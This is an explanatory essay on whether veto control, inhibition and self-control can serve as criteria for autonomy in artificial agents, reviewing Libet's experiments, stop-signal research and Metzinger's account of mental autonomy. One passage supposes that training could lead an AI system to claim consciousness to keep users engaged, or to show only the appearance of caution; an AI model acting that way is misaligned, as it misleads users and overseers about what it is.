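# Criteria for autonomy in artificial agents: veto, self-control and other human capacities as measures

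## What autonomy, inhibition and self-control mean

Autonomy is self-government, an agent's direction of its own conduct. The word joins the Greek for "self" and "law", and early on it described communities that lived under their own laws rather than a tyrant's. Philosophers later applied it to individual persons, and engineers now apply it to robots and computer programs. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed many tests of whether a machine can be autonomous in the way a person can. Many of these tests check whether the machine has a capacity that seems to mark autonomy in people, such as stopping an action at the last moment or standing behind one's own motives. A capacity proposed for this purpose is called a criterion of autonomy.

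Humans are the obvious place to start because they are the least disputed case of self-government. People also seem to judge other minds by human capacities without relying on a theory. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 completed online surveys in which respondents compared 13 characters two at a time, among them an infant, a chimpanzee, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Most of the surveys asked which of the two had more of some mental capacity. The answers fell along two dimensions. One, called Experience, included capacities such as hunger, fear and pain and accounted for 88 percent of the variation. The other, Agency, accounted for only 8 percent and comprised seven capacities, with self-control first, ahead of morality, memory and planning. But Agency was more closely related to blame. The more Agency respondents saw in a character,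 the more they thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for Experience). These findings describe how people perceive minds, so a robot's rating could rise or fall with no change in what the robot can do.

Taking people as the standard can also make the criteria for agency too strict. Some philosophers require an agent to have intentions built from beliefs and desires. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object that this requirement excludes most animals as well as machines. They point out that it is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. Anyone who borrows a criterion from the human case therefore needs to explain which part of that case matters.

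### Two senses of autonomy

The philosophical sense of autonomy retains the political idea of self-government. A region that claims autonomy rejects the authority of outsiders over its affairs, and an autonomous person has a comparable authority over her own actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), the standard examples of its failure are brainwashing and addiction. An addict who would rather resist her craving but cannot does not seem to be in charge of what she does, even though nobody is forcing her. Philosophers broadly agree on these examples but disagree about what exactly goes wrong in them.

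Metzinger (2013), in *The myth of cognitive agency*, identifies four aspects of autonomy in the philosophical tradition: rational self-control, independence in forming one's will, self-determination (being the cause of one's own decisions and actions) and self-formation (gradually becoming a coherent person). Independence in forming one's will includes freedom from one's own biases, needs and past conditioning.

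Engineers usually use "autonomy" to mean independence from an operator. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, reviewed how researchers in robotics and artificial life use the word and found that it commonly describes a robot that deals with its surroundings without ongoing human intervention. A robot can be autonomous in this sense even if its designers fixed every movement in advance. More recently, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which designers build an agent to operate without user involvement, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines it as an agent's ability to operate without human intervention or guidance. The better name for this is operational independence. It comes in degrees, and engineers have drawn up several scales for it, but *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard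 way to measure it.

Operational independence can amount to so little that even a thermostat has it. In *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, Sanchis (2007) discusses two influential definitions of an autonomous software agent. The computer scientists Jennings and Wooldridge required the agent to act without direct intervention by people or other agents and to control its own actions and internal state, and they accepted that a thermostat does so. Franklin and Graesser's definition, under which an agent pursues its own agenda, excludes a payroll program but includes a thermostat. Sanchis also objects that the first definition, read strictly, would exclude people, because they do not control all of their internal state or actions.

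Operational independence and self-government can each occur without the other. An addict has operational independence but, on many accounts, lacks self-government. A patient who decides to follow her doctor's orders exactly is the reverse case, because the doctor is involved at every step but the judgement that she should obey is her own. Among machines, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil cite the Mars rover and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Both do remarkable things by themselves, but the rover does not decide whether or how it explores.

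Writers on AI often shift from one sense of autonomy to the other. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) starts from autonomy as self-governance and infers the absence of direct, real-time human intervention. The addict and the rover show that this does not follow. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes the two senses as weak and strong autonomy. An agent with weak autonomy chooses the means to goals that others have given it, while one with strong autonomy can also set its own goals and revise the standards by which it evaluates them. The paper then places both on a single continuous spectrum, which is more doubtful, since a machine could run unsupervised for years without coming any closer to having a goal of its own. Some philosophers would rather not use the word for machines at all. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial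 Intelligence* (2024) reports their complaint that this use confuses autonomy with automaticity, the mere ability to move by oneself.

From here on, autonomy without a qualifier means self-government. (Researchers with a background in biology have a further sense, constitutive autonomy, for systems that produce and maintain themselves under the risk of ceasing to exist.)

### Inhibition, veto and self-control

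Inhibition is holding back an action that one has already prepared or begun. Someone who raises a hand to call the waiter for dessert and then lowers it has inhibited an action. Never thinking of ordering dessert doesn't count as inhibition, because there is no action to hold back.

A signal often prompts inhibition. The example in *“Free won’t” after a beer or two*, a study of alcohol and inhibition, is a traffic light that suddenly turns red. Psychologists reproduce this in the laboratory with the stop-signal task. *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition* (Schel, Kühn and colleagues, 2014) used a version in which 24 young adults saw a green arrow pointing left or right and had to press the matching button as fast as possible. On a quarter of the trials the arrow turned red, which meant they should not press.

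Intentional inhibition means deciding for oneself, without an external signal, to stop an action one was about to perform. Schel and colleagues studied it with a second task, in which a white marble rolls down a ramp. If the marble turns green, the participant must quickly press a button to keep it from crashing. If it stays white, the participant chooses whether to press or to inhibit the press and let the marble roll. The green trials were fast and frequent to build up a readiness to press. Without that readiness, a participant who did nothing might have decided early not to press, and there would have been no action to inhibit.

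A veto is a single act of intentional inhibition. Veto control is the ability to suspend or end one's own ongoing action, including mental actions such as working through a sum or dwelling on a grievance. Metzinger calls this ability "veto autonomy" and ascribes it to the whole person, not to the brain. A person can have the ability without using it, as when she lets a train of thought run on that she could end.

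Self-control is acting on one's considered judgement or longer-term goal against a competing impulse. *Grin and bear it!*, an experimental paper on inhibition, gives the examples of urges to eat, drink or buy something, which people often resist because they know they would regret giving in. *There Is No Free Won't* (Filevich, Kühn and Haggard, 2013) describes inhibition as an important aspect of self-control, but a person can inhibit an action without exercising self-control. A participant who lets a white marble roll has exercised a veto, but the outcome doesn't matter to them, so they have no temptation to resist and no longer-term goal to protect. A veto can even defeat self-control, as when a shy man who has resolved to telephone his landlord dials half the number and hangs up. Self-control also sometimes means carrying on, as when a runner keeps going despite an urge to stop.

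According to Metzinger, many forms of mental self-control, including control of one's own attention, presuppose the ability to stop. He does not count these as rational self-control, because no consciously held reason or argument guides them directly. An agent could therefore have a veto and use it well with little ability to reason. Autonomy has traditionally implied reasoning, and the proposed criteria differ on how autonomous such an agent would be.

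### Necessary, sufficient or only a sign

Calling the veto, or any other capacity, "the mark" of autonomy can mean at least three things. The first two are that the capacity is necessary for autonomy and that it is sufficient for it. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates both relations with standard examples. When the front door is locked, using the key is necessary for opening it without violence. If all elephants have trunks, being an elephant is sufficient for having one, so anyone who knows that Nellie is an elephant can conclude that she has a trunk. A condition can be necessary or sufficient without being both. For example, turning the key may not open the door, because someone may have bolted it from inside.

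The same entry has an example that fits the third meaning. Solange has a knack for spotting which seminars will be good, and she attends those. Her presence is a marker of a good seminar. It is evidence that the seminar is good but not part of what makes it good, since she may sit in silence and contribute nothing.

If veto control is necessary for autonomy, every autonomous agent has it, and a single autonomous agent without it refutes the claim. If it is sufficient, every agent that has it is autonomous, and an agent that can stop itself but still fails to govern itself refutes the claim. If it is a marker of autonomy, single exceptions barely weaken the claim, which depends on how reliably the two occur together. An objection that refutes one of these claims may not refute the others.

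Markers need particular care when applied to a different kind of creature. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes how researchers treat certain behaviour in animals as evidence, though not proof, that the animals can feel pain. This inference rests partly on the material substrate and evolutionary origin that animals share with humans, which AI systems lack. AI systems can also come to show the same behaviour for unrelated reasons. If a company trains a system to keep users engaged, and users engage more with a system that claims to be conscious, training may produce the claim whether or not it is true. Similarly, training that rewards the appearance of caution could produce a habit of pausing before risky actions.

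### An agent's own stop and a stop from outside

Artificial agents can be embodied or disembodied. An embodied agent senses and acts through a physical body, as animals and robots do. A disembodied agent is software that acts only through text, code or calls to other programs. A language-model agent is built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. Developers connect the model to tools such as a file system or a web browser and run it in a loop, so that the result of each step feeds into the next until the task is done. Most language-model agents are disembodied, but one that steers a robot is embodied.

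For either kind, we learn little from a halt until we know who or what caused it. If a worker stops a robot with its emergency button, the power to stop it belongs to the worker. An off switch does not give a machine a veto, just as a driver's ability to brake does not give the car one. Nor does a program have a veto because the operating system can refuse it permission to delete a file. But a machine with an off switch may still have a veto of its own, just as I can lower my arm myself even though a police officer could grab it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives outside authority more weight. It defines an agent as autonomous only when no principal (a person or body on whose behalf it acts) retains authority over its behaviour, wherever its goals came from. By this definition, an agent that could stop itself perfectly well would not be autonomous as long as an owner kept authority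 over it. The definition leaves open whether such an agent has a veto.

Intentional inhibition requires both the absence of an external signal and a decision of one's own. A software agent built by Sanchis meets only the first condition. It moves around a network of computers, collects the names of the users logged in on each and mails the list home. Before each move, one component picks a travel plan according to fixed rules. A second component then makes a random draw, which can keep the plan, replace it with a jump to a random machine, or select what Sanchis calls the empty policy, under which the agent goes nowhere and ends its run. Sanchis included the draw to protect the agent from recurring forms of command, and it does so, since no one orders the halt or can predict it. But the draw involves no weighing of reasons for or against moving on, so it is hard to see a decision in it.

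Restraint is harder to attribute when it follows a rule that a programmer wrote in advance. Suppose an agent never deletes a file changed in the last hour. Nobody intervenes when it holds back, but the programmer decided months earlier that it would. Whether the restraint belongs to the agent or the programmer depends on one's view of installed values, the goals and values that others put into an agent by training, programming or manipulation.

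Two cases will help compare the criteria. In the first, a software agent built on a language model is freeing space on a company's server. It has chosen a folder and written the command to delete it, but halts before sending the command. In the second, a warehouse robot has lifted a load over a rack and is about to lower it, but halts with the load in the air. Both machines halt by themselves: nobody has pressed a button or sent a message, no supervising program has refused the action, and no sensor has detected an obstacle. The cases differ in one physical respect. The robot could still have stopped halfway down, whereas the software agent could not have recalled its command once sent. The description deliberately leaves out why the machines halted. The cause could be a random draw like the one in Sanchis's program, a programmer's rule, or a comparison of the action with some longer-term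 goal.

Accounts of autonomy differ on how to judge such cases. Metzinger treats veto control as the defining feature of mental autonomy. Many philosophers instead use self-control or an agent's endorsement of its own motives as the criterion, and some add a condition on how the agent acquired those motives. Others ask whether the agent has goals of its own, alternatives to choose between and control over what it does. Researchers in a largely practical literature measure independence from human operators. Enactivists ground autonomy in the activity by which a living system produces and maintains itself, a view that *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates.

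## How people stop their own actions: the experiments

In proposing to define mental autonomy by veto control, Metzinger assumes that people can stop what they are doing. Experimenters can test this for small movements, such as pressing a key. Most of their studies use an external signal to prompt the stop, so that the experimenter knows exactly when stopping had to begin. Studies in which people decide for themselves to stop are harder to interpret, but the theory psychologists developed for studies with an external signal helps with these too.

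### The race between going and stopping

Logan and Cowan (1984) described stopping as a race between a "go" process, started by a stimulus to act, and a "stop" process, started by a control signal. If the stop process finishes first, the person withholds the action; otherwise, the action runs to completion. The control signal can be external, such as a tone, or an error that the person notices in her own performance. Logan and Cowan meant the theory to cover thoughts as well as movements.

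The model needs three quantities. Let *T* be the time the go process takes on a given trial, *D* the delay between the stimulus to act and the stop signal, and *S* the time the stop process takes, which psychologists call the stop-signal reaction time. The person fails to stop when

*T* < *D* + *S*.

Suppose someone's go times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 450 milliseconds (ms) and a standard deviation of 80 ms, and her stopping time is always 220 ms. If the stop signal comes after 150 ms, the stop process finishes at 370 ms. That is one standard deviation below her mean go time, so about 16 percent of her go processes will already have finished.

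| Delay of the stop signal | Stop process finishes at | Position relative to the mean go time | Failures to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 370 ms | one standard deviation earlier | about 16% |
| 230 ms | 450 ms | equal | 50% |
| 310 ms | 530 ms | one standard deviation later | about 84% |

Her ability to stop is the same in all three rows, so the failure rate alone is a poor measure of how well a person can stop. Experimenters want to know *S*, but a successful stop leaves no movement to time, so they calculate *S* from the stop-signal delay and the average go time. The stop-signal task in *Utility of Machine-Learning Approaches to Identify Behavioral Markers for Substance Use Disorders* used a tone as the stop signal. Its delay started at 250 ms, rose by 50 ms after every successful stop and fell by 50 ms after every failure. With these adjustments, the delay settles near the value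 at which the person fails half the time. At that delay, the stop process finishes at about the average go time, so subtracting the delay from the average go time gives *S*. In the example, subtracting 230 from 450 gives the original 220 ms.

According to *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents*, the stop-signal task is the only one of the usual impulsivity tasks that measures the cancelling of an action. The others measure restraint in starting one. The task's weak point is the assumption of independence, which holds that the go process runs the same course whether or not a stop signal appears. In 2021, Logan, of Vanderbilt University, and three other researchers reported "severe violations" of independence in such tasks, so published stopping times are best read as estimates.

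The race also implies a point of no return, after which a stop signal comes too late. Logan (2015), in *The Point of No Return*, traces the idea to Bartlett, who in 1958 described commitment to an action as increasing gradually until it is irrevocable. The irrevocable stage seems to come very late. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* (2024) points out that people who stop successfully have sometimes already begun to tense the muscles they would have used. In that study, participants applied force to a sensor before moving, and once the force dropped below a threshold, they moved whether or not there was a stop signal.

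### Libet and the last 200 milliseconds

In these tasks one stimulus prompts the action and another prompts the stop. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet instead studied movements that people begin by themselves. He used the readiness potential, a brain signal that Kornhuber and Deecke had described in 1965. It is a slow build-up of negative voltage over the brain's motor areas, and scalp electrodes can detect it more than a second before a self-initiated movement. The signal is small, so researchers usually average it over many movements. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*, Schultze-Kraft (2016) reproduces the first published trace, which is an average of 512 movements of the left hand.

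In *Time of conscious intention to act* (1983), Libet and his colleagues asked five people to flex a hand whenever they felt like it while they watched a spot circle a clock face. Afterwards each participant reported where the spot had been when the urge to move first appeared. The readiness potential began at least several hundred milliseconds before the reported urge, even in series where participants said that all 40 movements had been spontaneous. In *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), Libet put the start of the readiness potential at 550 ms before the movement and the urge at 200 ms before it. He concluded that the brain initiates the act unconsciously, but that the conscious person still has time to veto it. The time available is between 100 and 200 ms, depending on how one corrects for errors in the reports and for the time the final command takes to reach the muscles.

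Errors in the reports matter a lot because the window is so short. *Making sense of consciousness part 7*, an essay on the website LessWrong, describes experiments in which delayed video or sound made people's movements seem to happen some tens of milliseconds later than they did. The participants then judged that their decision had come later too. People seem to work out the time of the urge partly from what happens after it.

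To test the veto, Libet had participants prepare to move at a prearranged clock time and then hold back when the clock's moving spot was 100 to 200 ms short of it. They managed this, and a build-up resembling the readiness potential preceded the veto. He took the build-up to show that they had been preparing to move.

Libet's veto experiment is weak evidence that people can veto a spontaneous urge. The participants knew before each trial that they would not move, so they had decided against moving before the preparation began. They had no urge to overcome, since the experimenter had chosen the time of both the movement and the veto. The build-up in brain activity would be expected if they were rehearsing a movement or waiting for a known moment. In a spontaneous veto, a person intends to move and then changes their mind, which Libet's instructions ruled out.

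Libet gave the veto a large role in ethics. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* calls one reading of his view the free veto hypothesis. On this reading, someone who feels an unbidden urge to hit another person can still suppress it, and this ability preserves part of her moral responsibility. The paper objects that doing right often requires a positive act, such as throwing a rope to a drowning man, so vetoing bad impulses is not always enough.

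### Intentional inhibition in the scanner

In *To Do or Not to Do* (2007), Brass and Haggard had volunteers in a brain scanner press a key at moments they chose themselves. The volunteers also chose some trials on which to prepare the key press and then cancel it at the last moment. Brass and Haggard found that the dorsal fronto-median cortex, an area in the upper middle of the frontal lobes, was more active when participants cancelled than when they pressed the key. Participants with strong activity in this area also cancelled more often, according to Science 2.0's *The fronto median cortex and checking impulsive behavior*.

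The two researchers later divided intentional action into three decisions: what to do, when to do it and whether to do it at all. In Libet's main experiment, participants decided only when to move. A result about one of these decisions does not necessarily hold for the others. In 2008, for example, Soon and colleagues found brain activity that predicted, several seconds ahead, which hand a person would choose to move. This finding concerns the decision about what to do, and it leaves open whether the person could still have cancelled the movement. Filevich and colleagues note that people can decide whether to act at almost any stage of preparation, up to the point of no return.

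The "whether" is also the hardest of the three to study, because a successful veto leaves nothing to observe. Brass and Haggard had to trust that participants had prepared the presses they withheld. Later researchers used tasks that build a stronger readiness to act, such as the marble task, and found that other areas were involved. *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action* lists parietal and lateral prefrontal regions and the pre-supplementary motor area, which lies just in front of the areas that control movement. It is also unclear how the fronto-median area would stop an action. In Scientific American's *Impulse Stopping*, Brass suggested that it might act on the motor cortex directly or on the areas that form the intention to move.

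Brass and Haggard speculated that the area might contribute to "self-control". The Society for Neuroscience presented this as a discovery in a 2007 press release, *Area Responsible for ‘Self-Control’ Found in the Human Brain*. The Neurocritic objected in a 2007 blog post, *To do or not to do*, that pressing a button involves none of the emotion and desire that someone feels when gambling away her savings. However, *What makes the dorsomedial frontal cortex active* cites a study in which a similar region was active when gamblers decided to stop chasing their losses.

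But *Choosing not to act*, a study of how intentional inhibition develops, gives another reason to distinguish vetoes from self-control. People who described themselves as more impulsive chose to inhibit an action more often, whereas more impulsive people generally do worse when an external signal tells them to stop. As with the white marble, neither choice had consequences, so there was no temptation to resist.

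### A duel with a computer

None of these studies settled whether people can still cancel a movement of their own once the readiness potential has begun, or whether the movement then follows inevitably. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* by having a computer detect the readiness potential and signal people to stop as soon as it appeared.

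Twelve people were recruited for the experiment, but two were excluded because their readiness potentials were too weak for the computer to detect. The other ten played a game that Schultze-Kraft's dissertation describes in detail. Each sat in front of a screen with one foot near a pedal. When a light turned green, the player had to wait two seconds and could then press the pedal at any time, unless the light turned red. Players won a point for pressing on green and lost one for pressing on red. They completed an average of 326 trials each, in three stages.

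In the first stage the light turned red at random times. The researchers then used the recordings from this stage to train a program to distinguish brain activity in the 1.2 seconds before a movement from activity in the 1.2 seconds before a trial began. In the second stage, without the players' knowledge, the program examined their brain activity every 10 ms and turned the light red whenever it detected a coming movement. Before the third stage the researchers told the players about the predictions and asked them to be unpredictable. In 40 percent of the trials in the last two stages, the program recorded its prediction but left the light green, so that the researchers could see what the players would have done without a warning.

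*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* reports that players pressed on green in about two out of three trials against the random light, but in only one out of three against the predictor. In roughly 20 percent of trials they pressed although the light had turned red, and in roughly 15 percent their calf muscle became active but they stopped before reaching the pedal. In the remaining trials the light turned red and the players showed no sign of moving.

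These last trials are ambiguous. The players may have cancelled a movement they had begun to prepare, or the program may have wrongly detected one. Two findings suggest that at least some were real cancellations. First, when the light stayed green, many of the program's predictions came more than 200 ms before the muscle became active, so it could detect movements that early. The players hardly ever moved when the light turned red that far ahead. Second, a weakening of certain brain rhythms, which is a separate sign of preparation, was present in the ambiguous trials but absent when the random light of the first stage interrupted people.

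The researchers concluded that people can cancel a self-initiated movement after the readiness potential has begun, until about 200 ms before the muscle becomes active. After that they cannot avoid starting to move, but they can often still stop partway, because pressing the pedal took them another 316 ms on average. The 200 ms limit varies from trial to trial. *Probing for Intentions* reports that Matsuhashi and Hallett, who interrupted people with a probe at random moments, had found a limit of about 130 ms.

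In the duel, the players' own decision started the movement, but a red light stopped it. By the definitions used here, this is signal-driven inhibition, although the paper's title calls it vetoing. Seeing the light and reacting to it must have taken some of the 200 ms. The limit is close to the 220 ms stopping time in the worked example above, as expected from the race model. A person who changes her mind without any light might have an earlier or later point of no return, but the duel did not test this.

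The team has drawn different conclusions from the duel. *A Man vs. Machine Shootout Duel*, an earlier conference abstract by Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), reported that players could not win and concluded that voluntary control over the predictive brain signals is "highly limited". According to Therapy Toronto's *The brain-computer duel*, John-Dylan Haynes, a senior member of the team, later said that freedom was much less limited than people had thought. The two statements are compatible because the first is about control over the brain signals and the second is about freedom to act. The readiness potential looked the same in all three stages, so trying to be unpredictable did not help the players hide or change it, but they could still decline to make the movement that usually follows it.

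### What the readiness potential measures

Libet, and at first the designers of the duel, treated the start of the readiness potential as the start of preparation for a particular movement. In 2012 Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene proposed that much of it could be a by-product of averaging. In their model, activity in the motor system drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. If *x* is the level of activity, its change over a short time step Δ*t* is

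Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*) Δ*t* + noise.

*I* is a weak, constant push that comes from having agreed to move at some point. The term *kx* is a leak that pulls the activity down, more strongly the higher it gets. Together they keep the activity hovering below the threshold until a run of upward noise carries it over.

If a researcher lines up many trials at the moment of movement and averages them backwards in time, the result is a smooth curve that starts to rise long before the movement, much like the readiness potential. Every trial ends at the threshold, so every trial was climbing shortly before, while further back the ups and downs cancel out. Nothing happened in any single trial at the point where the average begins to rise. Averaging the temperatures before each year's hottest day would produce a similar climb, but that would not show that the heatwave was already settled a week ahead.

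The three researchers tested the model by interrupting people with a click at random moments and asking them to press at once. The quickest responses tended to follow a slow negative drift in the brain signal. This drift makes sense if those people happened to be near the threshold when the click came. It could not have been preparation for the click, because nobody could predict when the click would come.

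If this is right, Libet's 550 ms loses most of its importance. The brain need not have made an unconscious decision at that point, so there need be nothing for consciousness to overrule. The decision to move would come when the activity crosses the threshold, much closer to when people report the urge. The model also makes the duel less striking, because some of the players whom the red light caught early may not have been about to move at all. Their activity had drifted upwards and might have drifted down again. The weakened brain rhythms suggest that players were preparing to move in some of these trials, though people can prepare a movement without being committed to it.

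Other work also limits what one can infer from the readiness potential. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments by Maoz and colleagues in which the signal appeared before arbitrary choices but seemed to be absent before deliberate ones. If so, it may have little to do with the decisions for which we hold people responsible. *The Compass of Commitment* (2025) links the signal to inhibition, particularly the effort of suppressing movements that conflict with what one has set out to do. Researchers who disagree this much about what the signal is cannot yet use its onset to date a decision. The 200 ms limit is more secure because it depends only on when people moved and when the light turned red.

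### Unconscious causes of the veto

Libet believed that unconscious brain activity lies behind the urge to act but not behind the veto. This asymmetry is odd, because a decision to cancel is still a decision, and the same kinds of brain activity could lead up to it (Why Evolution Is True, *New paper on “free won’t” and its relevance to “free will”*, 2016).

Filevich and colleagues looked for such activity in *There Is No Free Won't*. They analysed brain recordings from 13 of 14 volunteers, each of whom completed 560 trials. A coloured circle signalled whether to press a key at once, press it after the shortest possible delay, not press, or choose freely between pressing at once and delaying. The researchers counted the delay as a brief inhibition. This solved Brass and Haggard's problem, because even an inhibited trial now ended in a movement the researchers could time. To keep participants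 ready to press, they required a fast response on 43 percent of the trials and paid participants for quick responses on these trials.

Before the circle appeared, participants did not know whether they would have a choice. Yet the brain signal that builds up in expectation of a cue was already stronger on trials where they then chose the fast press than on trials where they chose to delay. The difference was clear between 150 and 50 ms before the circle and faded in the last 50 ms. It did not appear on trials where the circle specified the response. The researchers concluded that chance fluctuations in the brain's state of preparation help determine whether people inhibit an action.

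The study is small and its statistical support is modest. The key comparison, between free and dictated trials, gave a *p*-value of 0.030, and the researchers did not correct the follow-up tests for the number they ran. The finding is also a difference between averages, which is far from enough to predict a single choice. The researchers counted the slower half of each participant's free responses as inhibited, so anyone who chose to delay on fewer than half the free trials would have had some fast presses counted as inhibitions. Low alertness can also slow responses, but the researchers point out that the two halves differed by around 600 ms, far more than lapses of attention usually produce.

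Still, better experiments would probably find some causes, so Libet's defenders can't rely on the size of the sample. A stronger reply is that the veto has causes, but they don't take it out of the agent's control. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* places Libet's work among the findings that people often regard as a threat to free will. These findings are a threat only if a decision with unconscious causes can't be the person's own. When a driver sees a child run into the road, the sight causes her to brake through brain processes she knows nothing about. We still say that she was in control, because she would have driven on if the road had been clear. On this view, a veto is likewise under a person's control if it depends on the person's reasons.

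Chance fluctuations are not reasons, and if they settled every veto, people would be no better off than Sanchis's program with its random draw. But on the free trials the participants had no reason to prefer a fast press to a slow one, so it isn't surprising that something trivial made the difference. Filevich and colleagues expect earlier brain activity to matter much less when a person has a clear instruction or a strong motive, and their dictated trials fit that expectation. Their experiment is good evidence against an uncaused veto, but it is hardly relevant to vetoes made for a reason, because it gave participants no reason to veto. A philosopher who thinks that freedom requires uncaused choices will reject this reply, but a veto was never more likely to be uncaused than a decision to act.

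Filevich and colleagues also call Libet's veto dualist. Dualism is the view that the mind is separate from the brain, and Libet's language does suggest that the brain starts an action and the conscious self steps in from outside to stop it. The phrase "a person vetoes her own brain" has the same fault, since whatever she uses to veto is also part of her brain. This objection works against Libet's claim that the veto has no basis in the brain, but not against the existence of vetoes. *Predict or classify*, which presents a model of voluntary movement, keeps Libet's word but rejects his dualism. It attributes the veto to specific brain networks that can block a movement after the decision to make it. When one process in a person inhibits another in this way, she has stopped herself in the same ordinary sense that she digests food or remembers her address.

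Dualist phrasing is hard to avoid, even for the critics. Haynes said that a person's decisions are not "at the mercy of" early brain waves, as if the waves were not the person's own. Filevich and colleagues write that the state of the brain influences the conscious decision "rather than vice versa", which also treats the two as separate. One could equally describe their data as showing that an earlier state of the brain influences a later one.

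The experiments make a good case that people can stop simple movements, including ones they began themselves, until roughly 130 to 200 ms before the movement starts. The evidence is strongest for stops that follow a signal. There is less evidence for stops that people decide on themselves, and it depends more on trusting that participants followed instructions. In all of these studies, participants stopped, or chose whether to stop, because an experimenter had asked them to. A soldier drilled to freeze at a shout might stop very quickly yet have no say in anything he does. Conversely, *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents* cites several meta-analyses that found differences on the stop-signal task in people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but it would be absurd to infer from a slower stop that they do not govern their own lives.

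## Veto control as the mark of autonomy

In *M-Autonomy* (2015), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, of the University of Mainz, argues in detail that autonomy depends on the ability to end one's own activity. He claims that someone who lacks this ability "cannot be said to be autonomous in any interesting sense". However, being able to stop a key press in time does not obviously make anyone autonomous.

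The ability to start an action gives an agent control over its first moment, but she needs the ability to stop to control the rest. For example, a man might start counting the tiles on a station wall and be unable to stop until he has counted them all. He may have chosen to start, and he may count without a mistake, but he will keep counting whatever he thinks of the project, even if his train is leaving. An ordinary person who counts every tile could have walked off at any point, so it was up to her that the counting continued.

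### Attention and reasoning

Metzinger applies this idea mainly to the mind. He counts turning one's attention to something, or working through a sum, as a mental action. Such an action has a goal and usually takes effort, and the person can stop it. When a loud bang draws someone's attention, she cannot prevent the shift, so he calls it an unintentional mental behaviour, though such behaviour can still be intelligent.

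He distinguishes two abilities that people use in mental action. Attentional agency is control over the focus of attention, and cognitive agency is control over deliberate thought. A person has mental autonomy when she can use either of them to steer the contents of her mind towards a goal. In his view, the crucial part is the veto, which means she must be able, in principle, to suspend or end every conscious process under way and know that she can.

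Metzinger claims that many forms of mental self-control presuppose veto autonomy. He gives little argument for this, but an example makes it plausible. Someone is reading a contract while her neighbours quarrel outside. Each time the quarrel catches her attention, she has to stop listening before she can go back to the contract. If she couldn't stop listening, her attention would stay on whatever was loudest, and she couldn't focus on the contract well enough to reason about whether to sign it.

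Reasoning therefore requires the veto, but Metzinger says rational self-control involves more than a veto. It means following reasons that one consciously holds. People often stop themselves without such reasons, as when someone catches herself brooding over a grievance and drops it. He considers this the more frequent and more basic case, and concludes that a creature could have a high degree of mental autonomy without rational self-control. He rules out rational self-control without mental autonomy. A mathematician who spots an error in her proof but cannot stop before the last line gains nothing from spotting it.

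Whether rationality requires a veto depends on how one defines rationality. Metzinger allows that one could define it without explicit reasoning, as a system's tendency to produce outputs that maximise some measure of success. A chess program can be highly rational in this sense even if it has no way to break off a calculation. So rationality requires a veto only in a more demanding sense, in which an agent examines and corrects its own thinking.

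### Mind wandering

Metzinger uses mind wandering to show what a mind is like without a working veto. Suppose a woman is reading a report and starts thinking about a holiday. Her eyes keep moving down the page, but she hasn't noticed that she has stopped reading, so it doesn't occur to her to stop daydreaming. The thoughts are hers and may be useful, but she doesn't control them. On his account, she lacks mental autonomy until she notices that her mind has wandered.

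He cites studies in which mind wandering takes up 30 to 50 percent of waking life. He makes a rough estimate of the daily total by taking 40 percent of a 16-hour day and adding thoughts during sleep, which people can also almost never control. He bases the estimate for sleep on how often people report having had something on their minds when researchers wake them. They do so after 81.9 percent of awakenings from REM sleep, the phase with the most elaborate dreams, and after 43 percent of awakenings from other sleep.

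| Part of the day | Conscious minutes | Minutes with mental autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, mind not wandering | 576 | 576 |
| Awake, mind wandering | 384 | 0 |
| REM sleep | 86 | 0 |
| Other sleep | 161 | 0 |
| Total | 1,207 | 576 |

Metzinger concludes that people lack mental autonomy for about two thirds of their conscious lives, but his own figures put the share at 52 percent, since the 576 autonomous minutes are 48 percent of the conscious total. Even if people's minds wandered for half of the waking day, the share without autonomy would rise only to 60 percent. He calls his estimate conservative because it leaves out illness and intoxication, so the true share could be higher.

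The true total could also be lower than Metzinger's. Psychologists use "mind wandering" both for drifting off without noticing ("zoning out") and for knowingly letting one's thoughts drift ("tuning out"). According to Metzinger, people who tune out keep their mental autonomy because they know they could stop at any moment. If the studies counted both kinds, his total includes time when people were autonomous by his own standard.

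Such lapses don't deprive anyone of the right to run her own life. A patient who refuses an operation and then starts to daydream has still refused it. Mental autonomy is control over a stretch of thinking while it lasts, and a person can lose it many times and still have autonomy over her life as a whole.

In 2013 Metzinger wrote that people whose minds are wandering lack the ability to stop. By 2015 he took the more moderate view that they keep the ability and lose only the conscious knowledge of having it. A handbook chapter (Metzinger 2017) likewise describes mind wandering as, among other things, a lack of self-knowledge. The 2015 view is more plausible, since a daydreamer who notices what she is doing can usually stop at once. It also adds a condition to the veto, because a person can deliberately use an ability only if her conscious representation of herself includes it.

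A 2018 commentary on the 2015 paper, also titled *M-Autonomy*, points out that if the daydreamer does not know she can stop, it is hard to explain how she ever does. Metzinger answers that an unconscious event, perhaps a chance one, usually restores her knowledge. She regains control without having decided to, and may then wrongly believe that she brought herself back.

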